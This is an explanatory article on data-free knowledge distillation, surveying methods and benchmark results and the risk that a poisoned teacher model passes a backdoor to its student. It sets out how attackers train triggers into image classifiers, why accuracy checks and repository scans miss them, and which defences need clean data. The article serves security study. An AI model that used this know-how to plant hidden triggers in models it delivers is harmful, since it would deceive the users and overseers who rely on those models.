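# Data-free knowledge distillation and the security risk of poisoned teacher models

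## Distillation, backdoors and the untrusted teacher

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Engineers use it when they want most of the teacher's accuracy on hardware too weak to run the teacher, such as a phone or a surveillance camera. Normally the student learns from the teacher's own training data or similar data. In data-free distillation, those data are unavailable, so the student learns from surrogate data, which can be images that a program synthesises with the teacher's help or real images unrelated to the task.

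The discussion so far assumes that the teacher can be trusted. But users often download the teacher from a stranger, who may have trained a backdoor into it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2023) reported that a student can acquire a poisoned teacher's backdoor through data-free distillation, even though nobody adds the trigger to the student's training data. The study used image classifiers, as most research on backdoors does.

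### Soft labels and the distillation loss

An image classifier computes one raw score, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In distillation the softmax has an extra setting, the temperature $\tau$. With $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k^{\tau} = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

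A human annotator gives an image a single hard label, such as "cat". The teacher gives a soft label, a list of probabilities that also contains information about which wrong answers are nearly right. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which gave distillation its name, uses the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier will rarely mistake it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives a geometric interpretation, in which high probabilities on several classes suggest that the image lies close to the boundary between them.

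To see the difference in numbers, suppose the teacher receives a photograph of a cat and computes logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's soft label, $\tau = 1$ | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Teacher's soft label, $\tau = 4$ | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |

A half-trained student might have logits of 6 for cat, 0 for dog and 4 for truck. It correctly picks cat, with the same probability as the teacher, 0.879, but it ranks truck above dog, the reverse of the teacher's order. Training on the hard label penalises a model only for giving the correct class a probability below 1. This penalty, the cross-entropy, is $-\ln 0.879 \approx 0.129$ for both student and teacher, so training on the hard label will never push dog above truck.

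Comparing the whole distributions exposes the confusion. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when the student's probabilities $q$ equal the teacher's probabilities $p$ and positive otherwise. In the example it comes to about 0.467 at $\tau = 1$, all of it from dog and truck. The distillation loss for an image $x$ is this divergence, computed at the chosen temperature and rescaled:

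$$L_{KD}(x) = \tau^2 \, D_{KL}\big(p_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

The subscripts $T$ and $S$ mark teacher and student. Training runs each image through both networks and adjusts only the student's weights to lower the average loss. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy with the soft label. The two versions differ by a term that depends only on the teacher, so they have the same gradient with respect to the student's weights.

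Distillation uses a temperature $\tau$ because probabilities close to zero hardly affect the loss, even when they hold most of the information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network rates one handwritten 2 as a thousand times likelier to be a 3 (one chance in a million) than a 7 (one in a billion), and rates another 2 the opposite way. Raising $\tau$ gives such differences more influence on the loss. In the three-class case, suppose the student matches the teacher except for a truck logit of 2 where the teacher has 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to that logit is $\tau(q - p)$, where $q$ and $p$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for truck. The gradient is 0.014 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.257 at $\tau = 4$, nearly nineteen times as large. The loss includes the factor $\tau^2$ because the gradients would otherwise shrink roughly as $1/\tau^2$. At very high temperatures,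 and with logits centred on zero, distillation amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) write the standard training objective as a weighted sum of this divergence loss and an ordinary hard-label loss. Data-free distillation has no true labels, so only the divergence from the teacher remains. The student therefore learns only from the teacher's outputs, with no other training signal to correct the teacher's errors.

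*Knowledge Distillation* (Gou, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term response-based distillation for methods in which the student copies the teacher's final outputs. In feature-based methods, the student also matches the activations of the teacher's inner layers, and in relation-based methods, it matches relationships between layers or between samples. Hong and colleagues study response-based distillation, which needs only the teacher's outputs and works with any student architecture.

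Hinton and colleagues tested how much a large network can teach a smaller one through its outputs alone, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained on hard labels without regularisation, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for the class 3 was too low. After the researchers raised that bias by 3.5, a value they chose because it gave the best test results, the student got all but 14 of the threes right.

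A student can learn to handle a kind of input that is absent from its training data, because the teacher's outputs on other inputs carry information about it. This result with digits does not by itself show that backdoors transfer the same way, since a trigger is a more unusual input than a digit. But it does mean that the absence of triggers from the training set does not prove that the student has no backdoor.

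### What a backdoor is

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier for US street signs that classified ordinary signs correctly but labelled stop signs with a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, as speed-limit signs. The backdoor reduced accuracy on images without the sticker by less than 1%.

An attacker gets a model like this by training it on two tasks at once. In the notation of Hong and colleagues, the attacker looks for the teacher $T$ that minimises

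$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(T(x),\,y) + L(T(x+\delta),\,t)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image from the training distribution $D$, $y$ is its true class, $\delta$ is the trigger, $t$ is the attacker's target class, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The term $L(T(x), y)$ trains the teacher on the clean task, which is to classify normal images correctly. The term $L(T(x+\delta), t)$ trains the backdoor, which is to output $t$ for any image that carries the trigger. In practice the attacker usually stamps the trigger on a fraction of the training images, changes their labels to $t$ and trains as usual. Hong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images for their teachers. In clean-label attacks, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class.

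Gu and colleagues compare a backdoored network to two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the classifier whenever the detector fires. An attacker who must deliver a standard architecture cannot add a second network, but can train a single network on both tasks. The same weights then classify images and detect the trigger, so there is no separate detector to find.

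Triggers differ in how much of the image they change. A local trigger is a small patch, for instance a checkerboard of 3 × 3 pixels in a corner. A global trigger changes the whole image. The best-known global attack, Blended, mixes the photograph with a second picture, often one of Hello Kitty. As *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) has the formula, the triggered image is

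$$\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t_{\text{img}}$$

where $t_{\text{img}}$ is the second picture and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how visible it is. Other global triggers add a faint wave pattern or warp the image slightly. Of the nine attacks in a table in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), seven are global. The border is not sharp: one of the two local attacks typically alters few pixels, yet its pattern can affect the image as a whole. The same table also separates static triggers, which are identical on every image, from dynamic ones, which the attacker computes afresh for each image.

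Researchers describe a poisoned model with two numbers, whose definitions have been stable since at least *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020). Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. One of the teachers Hong and colleagues trained, with a small grid pattern as its trigger, had a clean accuracy of 92.1% and an ASR of 99.9%.

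An attack success rate of a few per cent is not a sign of a backdoor, since a clean model also misclassifies some images as the target class. If the triggered test set includes images of the target class, even a clean model with perfect accuracy scores 10% on a balanced ten-class problem.

ASR and clean accuracy each mean little without the other, since a defence can bring the ASR to zero while making the model useless. Yet many papers report only one. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that an ASR was reported for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, while clean accuracy was reported for 48% and 39%, respectively.

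### Missing data and borrowed teachers

The most common reason for working without the training data is that the law or a contract forbids sharing it. Hong and colleagues point to the strict rules that many countries have on facial images, financial records and medical information. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, add copyright and confidentiality. A company can often publish a model when it cannot publish the photographs or scans used to train it. This creates the demand for data-free methods and also motivates *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025).

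The other obstacle is the size of the training data. Hinton and colleagues ran some of their experiments on JFT, an internal Google dataset of 100 million labelled images. Even an owner willing to share a dataset that large would have trouble sending it, and few recipients could store it. By contrast, the teachers that Hong and colleagues distilled were files of between 0.7 and 2.2 megabytes.

A user in this position gets the teacher from someone else, and it may arrive poisoned. The most open source is a public repository such as Hugging Face, GitHub or Zenodo, where anyone can upload a model. Repositories scan files for security problems, but Wang and Zhao note that these scans are static. They do not check how the model behaves when it runs, and a backdoor exists only in that behavior. A poisoned teacher can also come from a vendor. Gu and colleagues describe a user who pays an outside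 firm to train a network and gets back a file of weights.

The third is federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, each train a model on data that stay on their own machines, and a server combines these models into a shared one. Some systems combine them by data-free distillation because clients with different hardware run models with different architectures. A malicious client can then submit a poisoned model as one of the teachers.

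Checking accuracy does not help with any of these. Gu and colleagues assume a suspicious user who tests the delivered model on private validation images and rejects it if the accuracy falls below a threshold. A well-made backdoored model passes because it is also trained to be accurate on clean images, and the validation images do not contain the trigger. A user doing data-free distillation has no task data and so no validation set, which means they cannot measure even clean accuracy. Measuring the ASR would also require knowing the trigger. Papers can report both numbers for a student because the researchers have the test set and planted the backdoor themselves.

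### The threat model

The papers' threat models largely agree on what the attacker can do. The attacker has full control of the teacher's training, including the data, labels, loss and final weights, but loses that control once the teacher is released. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, specify that the attacker can influence neither the distillation process nor the student's architecture. Wang and Zhao go further and assume the attacker doesn't know the architecture, loss, temperature or other settings the user will choose. Once the student is in use, the attacker must still present it with the trigger, for example by putting a sticker on a sign or submitting an altered image.

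The attack succeeds if the student remains reasonably accurate on clean inputs and assigns triggered inputs to the target class. The attacker may give the teacher a standard backdoor and hope that it survives distillation, or may tailor the teacher's training to help it survive.

The papers make different assumptions about the user. In Wang and Zhao, the user distils on real, clean images from roughly the distribution that the attacker trained on. Lee and colleagues also start from clean data, but observe that users in practice may turn to a public substitute set or to synthetic images. In Hong and colleagues, the user is also the defender and has no clean images from the task. This user has the teacher and can inspect its weights and run any input through it, but does not know the trigger, the target class or whether a backdoor exists.

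That last version is the threat model of data-free distillation proper, and it rules out most of the standard defences. According to Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed work on a model after training, which is when the user receives the teacher. But researchers in the field routinely assume that the defender has a clean holdout set. Abad and colleagues call the stronger assumption of access to clean training data unrealistic for models that spread through sites such as Hugging Face. They suggest that defences rely instead on fresh samples from the same distribution, but the data-free user does not have those either.

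Some backdoor removal methods fine-tune the suspect model, training it further until the backdoor fades, and need clean, correctly labelled images to preserve its performance on the normal task. Others prune the neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and typically use clean images to identify them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested seven removal methods and gave each a clean set equal to 5% of the original training data. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, that is 2,500 images.

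They also replaced the real images with synthetic ones or with images from an outside collection. The cleaned models then lost a good deal of accuracy on clean inputs, most of all under fine-tuning. The substitutes sometimes removed the backdoor better than real images did, apparently because they push the weights further from the attacker's values. Some removal methods use no data. Wei and colleagues judge that these work against certain attacks but often struggle with other model types or more sophisticated triggers.

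## How a student is trained without the original data

In data-free distillation, the student still learns by lowering the KL divergence between its outputs and the teacher's, but the images have to come from somewhere other than the original training data.

Random noise is the easiest training input to generate. In *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained students on Gaussian noise, with the teacher's outputs as labels. The students reached 88.0% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On photographs, they reached only 14.9% on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 1.4% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%.

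Random noise is a poor substitute for training photographs largely because the teacher's outputs hardly vary across noise images. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, fed 1,000 images of uniform noise to each of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks classified most of them as birds or frogs. A student trained on such images sees almost no examples that the teacher classifies as trucks or ships. To get a wider range of outputs from the teacher, researchers have recovered images from the teacher itself, trained generators to find inputs on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ, and used real photographs of unrelated things.

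### Recovering images from the teacher

Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts a network's weights, model inversion keeps the teacher's weights fixed and adjusts an image. It starts from noise, computes how each pixel affects the teacher's score for a chosen class, changes the pixels slightly to raise that score, and repeats the last two steps thousands of times. DeepDream, a technique for visualising networks, works this way, with extra penalties that keep the image smooth.

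DeepDream images make poor training data. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used them to distil a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, into an 18-layer ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's accuracy was 95.4% and the student's was 30.0%. The images produce the right class score at the end of the network, but nothing makes their activations in earlier layers resemble those of photographs.

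Yin and colleagues' own method, DeepInversion, fixes this with information that most convolutional classifiers already contain. These networks use batch normalisation, a type of layer that keeps activations in a steady range during training. Each layer of a convolutional network computes many channels, and each channel responds to some pattern in the image. For every channel, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the activations from the current batch of images and divides by their standard deviation. After training, the network may receive one image at a time, which is too little to compute reliable statistics from, so the layer uses running averages of each channel's mean and variance that it kept during training. These averages are stored in the model file, so anyone who downloads the model also gets a rough statistical summary of the activations that the training images produced at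 each layer.

DeepInversion penalises synthetic images whose statistics differ from the stored ones. With $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ for the stored means and variances of layer $l$, and $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ for those of a batch of synthetic images $\hat{x}$, the batch-normalisation loss is

$$R_{BN}(\hat{x}) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l\|_2 + \sum_l \|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_l^2\|_2$$

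Suppose a layer has a single channel with a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored variance of 1. If the synthetic batch gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, the layer adds 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 to the loss. The complete objective combines this with the class score and DeepDream's smoothness penalties:

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; L(T(\hat{x}), y) + R_{prior}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_f R_{BN}(\hat{x})$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy with the chosen class $y$, $R_{prior}$ contains the smoothness penalties, and $\alpha_f$ sets the weight of the batch-normalisation loss. The procedure is short:

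1. Fill a batch with random noise and choose a class for each image.
2. Run the batch through the teacher and compute the loss from its final outputs and from the statistics of its layers.
3. Change the pixels to lower the loss. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times for CIFAR-10.
4. Store the images, make more batches, and distil the student on the collection.

The batch-normalisation loss raised the ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 30.0% to 91.4%. Yin and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 to make images for ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on other classifiers. VGG-11, which has a quite different design, assigned 80.1% of them to the intended class, compared with 6.7% for DeepDream images. The images therefore contain features that several networks associate with the class, not only quirks of one teacher.

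But matching the average and spread of the training data does not prevent the images from resembling one another. Yin and colleagues note that their images tend to have similar colours and backgrounds. To get more variety they developed Adaptive DeepInversion, which makes new images while the student is training. It adds the term

$$R_{compete}(\hat{x}) = 1 - JS\big(p_T(\hat{x}), p_S(\hat{x})\big)$$

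where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Lowering this term pushes the images towards cases on which the student disagrees with the teacher, while the class term keeps the teacher confident. The resulting images are ones the teacher recognises and the student does not yet. With them, the ResNet-18 student reached 93.3%.

The main drawback is speed, since the program has to optimise every image separately. Producing 215,000 ImageNet-sized images took 2,800 hours of computing on NVIDIA V100 graphics processors. Starting at half the resolution and enlarging the images partway through cut this to about 260 hours.

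A generator is a network that turns a vector of random numbers into an image. Once trained, it can produce any number of images quickly, without optimising each one separately. Chen and colleagues used a generator in their method, DAFL, a few months before DeepInversion. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator trains alongside a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. Training a discriminator requires real images, so DAFL uses the teacher instead and leaves it unchanged.

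A classifier has no output for "real" or "fake", so DAFL needs other signs that an image resembles the training data. The generator's loss, averaged over a batch, is

$$L_G = L(T(x), \hat{y}) - \alpha \|f_T(x)\|_1 - \beta H(\bar{p})$$

In the first term, $\hat{y}$ is the class the teacher ranks highest for the image $x$, so lowering the term makes the teacher more confident in that class. The second term rewards strong activations $f_T(x)$ just before the final layer, because trained filters tend to respond more strongly to real images than to noise. In the third, $\bar{p}$ is the average of the teacher's output probabilities over the batch and $H$ is its entropy, which is highest when all classes appear equally often. Training alternates between updating the generator to lower this loss and distilling the teacher into the student on newly generated images.

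The entropy term is essential because without it a generator can achieve a low loss by making every image a confident example of one class. On MNIST, students trained with only the other two terms reached 42.1% accuracy, worse than the 88.0% Chen and colleagues got from an untrained generator. The confidence and entropy terms together gave 97.3%, and all three terms gave 98.2%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, students trained with the full method reached 92.2% and 74.5%, compared with 95.6% and 77.8% for their teachers.

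*Robustness and Diversity Seeking Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) reported that DAFL can fail to converge when the weight $\beta$ is too high and fluctuates strongly when it is too low. The paper also measured the activation term at −7.96 for MNIST but only −0.17 for CIFAR-10, and dropped it as useless. However, Chen and colleagues found that the term gave a gain of about one percentage point on MNIST, so it may just matter less on photographs.

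### Training a generator against the student

DAFL's generator takes no account of what the student already knows. Micaelli and Storkey made the student's errors the generator's only objective, in a method usually called ZSKT, for zero-shot knowledge transfer. The generator $G$ turns a noise vector $z$ into an image, and training solves

$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[D_{KL}\big(T(G(z)) \,\|\, S(G(z))\big)\big]$$

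The student's weights change to lower the disagreement with the teacher and the generator's weights change to raise it. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of noise vectors, turn them into images with the generator, and run the images through both networks.
2. Adjust the generator once to increase the KL divergence.
3. Keep the images fixed and adjust the student ten times to decrease it.

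For CIFAR-10, Micaelli and Storkey ran 80,000 rounds. The student takes more training steps than the generator, so it usually learns the current images before the generator is updated again. The generator can then raise the divergence only by producing new images. Where the architectures allow it, the student also learns to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in the image the inner layers are most active. Leaving these out lowered accuracy by about two points.

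The direction of the divergence also affects the student's accuracy. When the teacher's distribution comes first, the loss heavily penalizes the student for giving a tiny probability to a class to which the teacher gives a high one, so the student learns to spread its probabilities when uncertain. This makes it harder for the generator to find inputs on which the two models disagree strongly. When Micaelli and Storkey reversed the divergence or used the Jensen–Shannon version, the student's accuracy dropped significantly.

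The loss has no term for realism. Early in training the generated images look like coarse textures, and after about a tenth of the run most are high-frequency patterns meaningless to a human viewer.

Micaelli and Storkey tested WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width. WRN-40-2 has 40 layers and 2.2 million weights, and WRN-16-1 has 16 layers and 0.2 million. Distilling the first into the second with ZSKT gave 83.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than seven points below the 91.0% that the small network reaches when trained on the real labelled images. The gap was smaller for a student with 0.7 million weights, which scored 89.7% without the data and 94.0% with it. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, ZSKT reached 94.1%, close to the 95.9% from distillation with all 73,000 real images.

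A generator like this can still produce near-copies of a few images, a failure known as mode collapse. Fang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, addressed it by making diversity part of the loss. Their method, CMI, starts from the objectives already described and adds them up:

$$L_{inv} = \alpha L_{bn} + \beta L_{cls} + \gamma L_{adv}$$

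The program that generates the training images minimises the sum of the batch-normalisation loss, the cross-entropy with a chosen class, and the negative of the teacher–student divergence. Many different images satisfy all three terms equally well, but the sum does not penalise repetition, so the program can make the same image repeatedly.

CMI therefore keeps a memory bank of the images it has made and adds a contrastive loss, borrowed from methods that learn from unlabelled photographs. For each image $x_i$, the program makes an altered version $x_i^+$, for instance by cropping. A small extra network $h$ maps images to vectors, using the teacher's features as its input, and $\text{sim}$ measures how closely two of these vectors point in the same direction. The loss is

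$$L_{cr} = -\mathbb{E}_i\left[\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(x_i, x_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(x_i, x_j^-)/\tau)}\right]$$

where the $x_j^-$ are other images, including old ones from the memory bank, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss is low when an image resembles its own altered version and differs from everything else, so a near-duplicate of an earlier image is expensive.

CMI makes its images in batches. For each batch, it starts a new generator from random weights, optimises the generator, the noise vectors and the network $h$ together, and adds the finished images to the memory bank. Each generator therefore produces only a small part of the data. Fang and colleagues also limited the adversarial term to images that the teacher and student assign to the same class, because they reasoned that images with a very large disagreement may be useless outliers. Raising the divergence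 between the two models on these images moves the images towards the boundary between classes rather than in an arbitrary direction.

With a WRN-40-2 teacher, CMI trained a WRN-16-1 student to 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 86.0% without the contrastive loss, to 87.7% without the modified adversarial term, and to 83.7% when CMI optimised pixels directly instead of through a generator.

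The table below gives test accuracies in per cent from Fang and colleagues' comparison. "Real data" means the student trained on the original labelled images. An asterisk marks numbers Fang and colleagues obtained by running another group's method.

| Dataset, teacher → student | Real data | DAFL | ZSKT | Adaptive DeepInversion | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 93.3* | 93.3 | 94.8 |
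| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-1 | 91.1 | 65.7* | 83.7 | 83.0* | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 77.1 | 74.5 | 67.7* | 61.3* | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-1 | 65.3 | 22.5* | 30.2* | 53.8* | 57.9 |

With the large ResNets, CMI nearly matches training on real data. The small networks are much harder, especially with 100 classes. Fang and colleagues point out that WRN-40-2 has about a tenth of the parameters of ResNet-34 and so stores less information about its training data. The student is also tiny, which makes it less able to tolerate imperfect training images. The starred results need some caution because methods often do worse when a competitor runs them, and DAFL is known to be sensitive to its settings. Still, DAFL and ZSKT reached only 22% to 40% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with all three WideResNet pairs that Fang and colleagues tried.

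### Using unrelated real images

Someone without the original photographs usually has access to others. The student can train directly on these, with the teacher's outputs as labels, even if none of them shows any of the teacher's classes.

In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) trained a student on patches from a single detailed photograph, at most 2,560 pixels wide. They cut many random patches from it, then rotated, sheared and recoloured them. During distillation they also combined patches, for example with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one patch into another, and gave the teacher and student the same altered patch. The method uses no generator and optimises only the student.

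When teacher and student both used the WRN-40-4 architecture, students distilled on the patches reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.3% and 78.1% for students distilled on the original 50,000 photographs. The method also worked on audio. On a 12-class test of spoken keywords, a student trained on clips cut from a five-minute recording reached 84.2%, compared with 95.2% for its teacher.

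Results got worse when the student was smaller than the teacher, and getting a smaller model is the usual reason for distilling. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 student with a ResNet-56 teacher reached 52.4% when trained on patches of one image, compared with 67.0% when trained on the real images. At ImageNet scale, Asano and Saeed's best student scored 69.0%, only half a point below its ResNet-18 teacher, but that student was a double-width ResNet-50, which is much larger than the teacher. A student the same size as the teacher reached 66.2%.

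The student's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of picture. A smaller student reached 66.1% on CIFAR-100 with a busy picture of animals, 39.7% with a Hubble telescope image, and 19.5% with an image of random noise. Accuracy rose roughly with the size of the compressed picture file, a crude measure of how much detail the picture contains.

With the same ResNet-50 teacher, patches from 1,000 real ImageNet photographs trained a better student than patches from Asano and Saeed's best single picture, a city scene. The photographs gave 50.9% on ImageNet after 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the city scene gave 45.6%. Asano and Saeed also report a higher score of 56.8% for the city scene after 50 epochs, but that run used a different teacher.

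Larger collections of unrelated photographs have also worked well. Chen and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher using CIFAR-100 images, and the student reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with only 28.3% using MNIST digits. Yin and colleagues distilled an ImageNet teacher using 127,000 photographs from MS COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes that had not been selected for the task. After 90 epochs the student reached 72.3%, compared with 68.0% after the same number of epochs on DeepInversion images, which are made to imitate the training data.

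*Distillation from heterogeneous unlabeled collections* (2022) argues that it is more practical to replace the original data with a collection of unlabelled images than to manufacture inputs. Manufacturing them takes thousands of adversarial perturbations or a whole generator, and adds settings that are difficult to tune without data. Unlabelled images avoid most of this. Micaelli and Storkey are more sceptical about substitutes, arguing that the datasets people cannot publish, such as medical scans of various diseases, are often the hardest to replace. The good results with CIFAR-100 and MS COCO come from everyday photographs that have much in common with the missing data, so they do not show how well a substitute would work for a scan classifier.

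### Why wrong-looking images teach the right boundaries

Distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's function, which assigns probabilities to every possible input, whatever it depicts. This is why a student can learn to recognise horses from abstract patterns or from pieces of a city scene.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose logits are $Wx + b$ for an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values. If a student of the same form matches the teacher's probabilities on $d + 1$ inputs in general position, it matches them on all inputs. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so 3,073 images of random noise would be enough.

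Most image classifiers behave like an enormous number of linear pieces joined together, so what the student learns in one region of the input space may not hold in another. Plain noise is not enough for CIFAR-10 because it falls in a region where the teacher predicts "bird" or "frog" almost regardless of the details. Useful inputs can look meaningless, but they have to activate the features that the teacher uses on real photographs.

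The adversarial objective tends to find inputs where several classes meet, because disagreement between teacher and student is easier to produce there. Far from real images, the teacher's answers vary little, so a generator soon runs out of disagreement. In ZSKT, the teacher's top class had an average probability of about 0.8 on the generated images and the student's only about 0.3, which suggests that the images lie close to the student's decision boundaries. Micaelli and Storkey also ran a toy version with two-dimensional points instead of images. The points moved along the boundaries where the networks disagreed, and after a few steps the student's boundaries were indistinguishable from the teacher's.

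"Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching" (ZSKT) also tests whether the student's decision boundaries match the teacher's near real photographs. The test starts from an image that both networks give the same label, such as "cat", and changes the pixels step by step until the student's answer becomes "dog". If the boundaries agree, the teacher's probability for "dog" should rise at the same time. On CIFAR-10, the two networks' probabilities differed by 0.22 on average for the ZSKT student and by 0.68 for a student distilled on real images. On SVHN, the differences were 0.09 and 0.64. The ZSKT student's boundaries near real images therefore followed the teacher's more closely, even though it had never received a real image.

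A student can closely match its teacher near the decision boundaries and still lose accuracy, as ZSKT's seven-point drop on CIFAR-10 shows. A student given real data is trained on few images near the boundaries but on many ordinary examples like those in the test set.

Some of the generated images are adversarial examples, in which tiny pixel changes switch the teacher's answer. Micaelli and Storkey cite earlier research in which classifiers trained on such imperceptible features still generalised to real data. A network can use patterns that people do not notice, and the student must learn those patterns too in order to imitate the teacher. The search that generates these images can also find a backdoor trigger.

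Pieces of a photograph work because they contain real edges, textures and shapes, which occur in every kind of object. Asano and Saeed compared the student's internal features for training patches and for real CIFAR-10 images. The patches formed a cluster in the middle and the real images lay around the outside, so the student must extrapolate. It was often more confident on real images than on anything it had trained on. Asano and Saeed suggest that the student learned many separate features from the patches, and that a real object activates many of them at once. In an ImageNet student trained only on the city scene, they found a neuron that responds to panda-like images.

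### Access, cost and tuning

The methods differ in how much access to the teacher they require. Single-image distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so it works through an online service that keeps the model private. It also works, though less well, when the service returns only the top class. Losing the probabilities lowered a student's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.0% to 43.8% on ImageNet.

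All the image-making methods need gradients, which measure how a change in the pixels would change the teacher's output. Computing them normally requires the teacher's weights. DAFL's training procedure sends gradients back through the teacher, and one of its loss terms uses the teacher's internal features, although Chen and colleagues present the method as suitable for networks whose parameters are unknown. DeepInversion and CMI also depend on stored batch-normalisation statistics, which many transformer-based image models lack because they use a different kind of normalisation.

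| Method | What it needs from the teacher | Main cost | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | Weights and batch-normalisation statistics | Optimising every image separately | Images share colours and backgrounds |
| DAFL | Gradients and inner features | Long joint training, 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 | Poorly chosen loss weights, small networks |
| ZSKT | Gradients, and inner activations for the attention maps | 80,000 rounds with ten student steps each | Many classes combined with small networks |
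| CMI | Weights, batch-normalisation statistics and inner features | A new generator for every batch | Still well below real data on CIFAR-100 with small networks |
| Single image | Outputs only | Long training of the student | Pictures with little detail, students smaller than the teacher |

In Hong and colleagues' study of poisoned teachers, the student converged after 170 epochs with 10,000 real images, 200 with CMI, 400 with ZSKT and 500 with single-image distillation. The amount of work in an epoch differs between methods, so the counts show only that training takes longer with surrogate data.

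Published accuracies probably overstate what a user without data would get. Yin and colleagues chose DeepInversion's loss weights for CIFAR-10 by searching for the values that gave the best student accuracy, and Chen and colleagues set aside 10,000 MNIST images to tune DAFL. A user with no task images can do neither. Micaelli and Storkey did more to address this problem. They tuned ZSKT roughly on one pair of networks on CIFAR-10 and kept those settings for everything else, including SVHN. Halving or doubling most of the settings made no difference to the student. Fang and colleagues did not find the same robustness in their tests on CIFAR-100.

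### ImageNet and the methods since 2021

Data-free distillation has little room left to improve large student networks on CIFAR-10. The best ResNet-18 student in Fang and colleagues' comparison, trained with a method called LS-GDFD, reached 95.0% accuracy, 0.2 points below the same network trained on real data. Small student networks and datasets with many classes are better tests of these methods.

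On ImageNet, the hardest common benchmark, a student trained for 250 epochs on 140,000 DeepInversion images reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for its teacher. Both were ResNet-50s, so the result doesn't show how well a smaller student would perform. Yin and colleagues came closer to practical use in their pruning experiments, where they removed filters from a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy and then retrained the smaller network by distillation from the original. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

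| Images used for retraining | 20% of filters removed | 50% of filters removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ImageNet photographs | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| 127,000 MS COCO photographs | 73.8 | 66.0 |
| Adaptive DeepInversion images | 73.3 | 60.7 |
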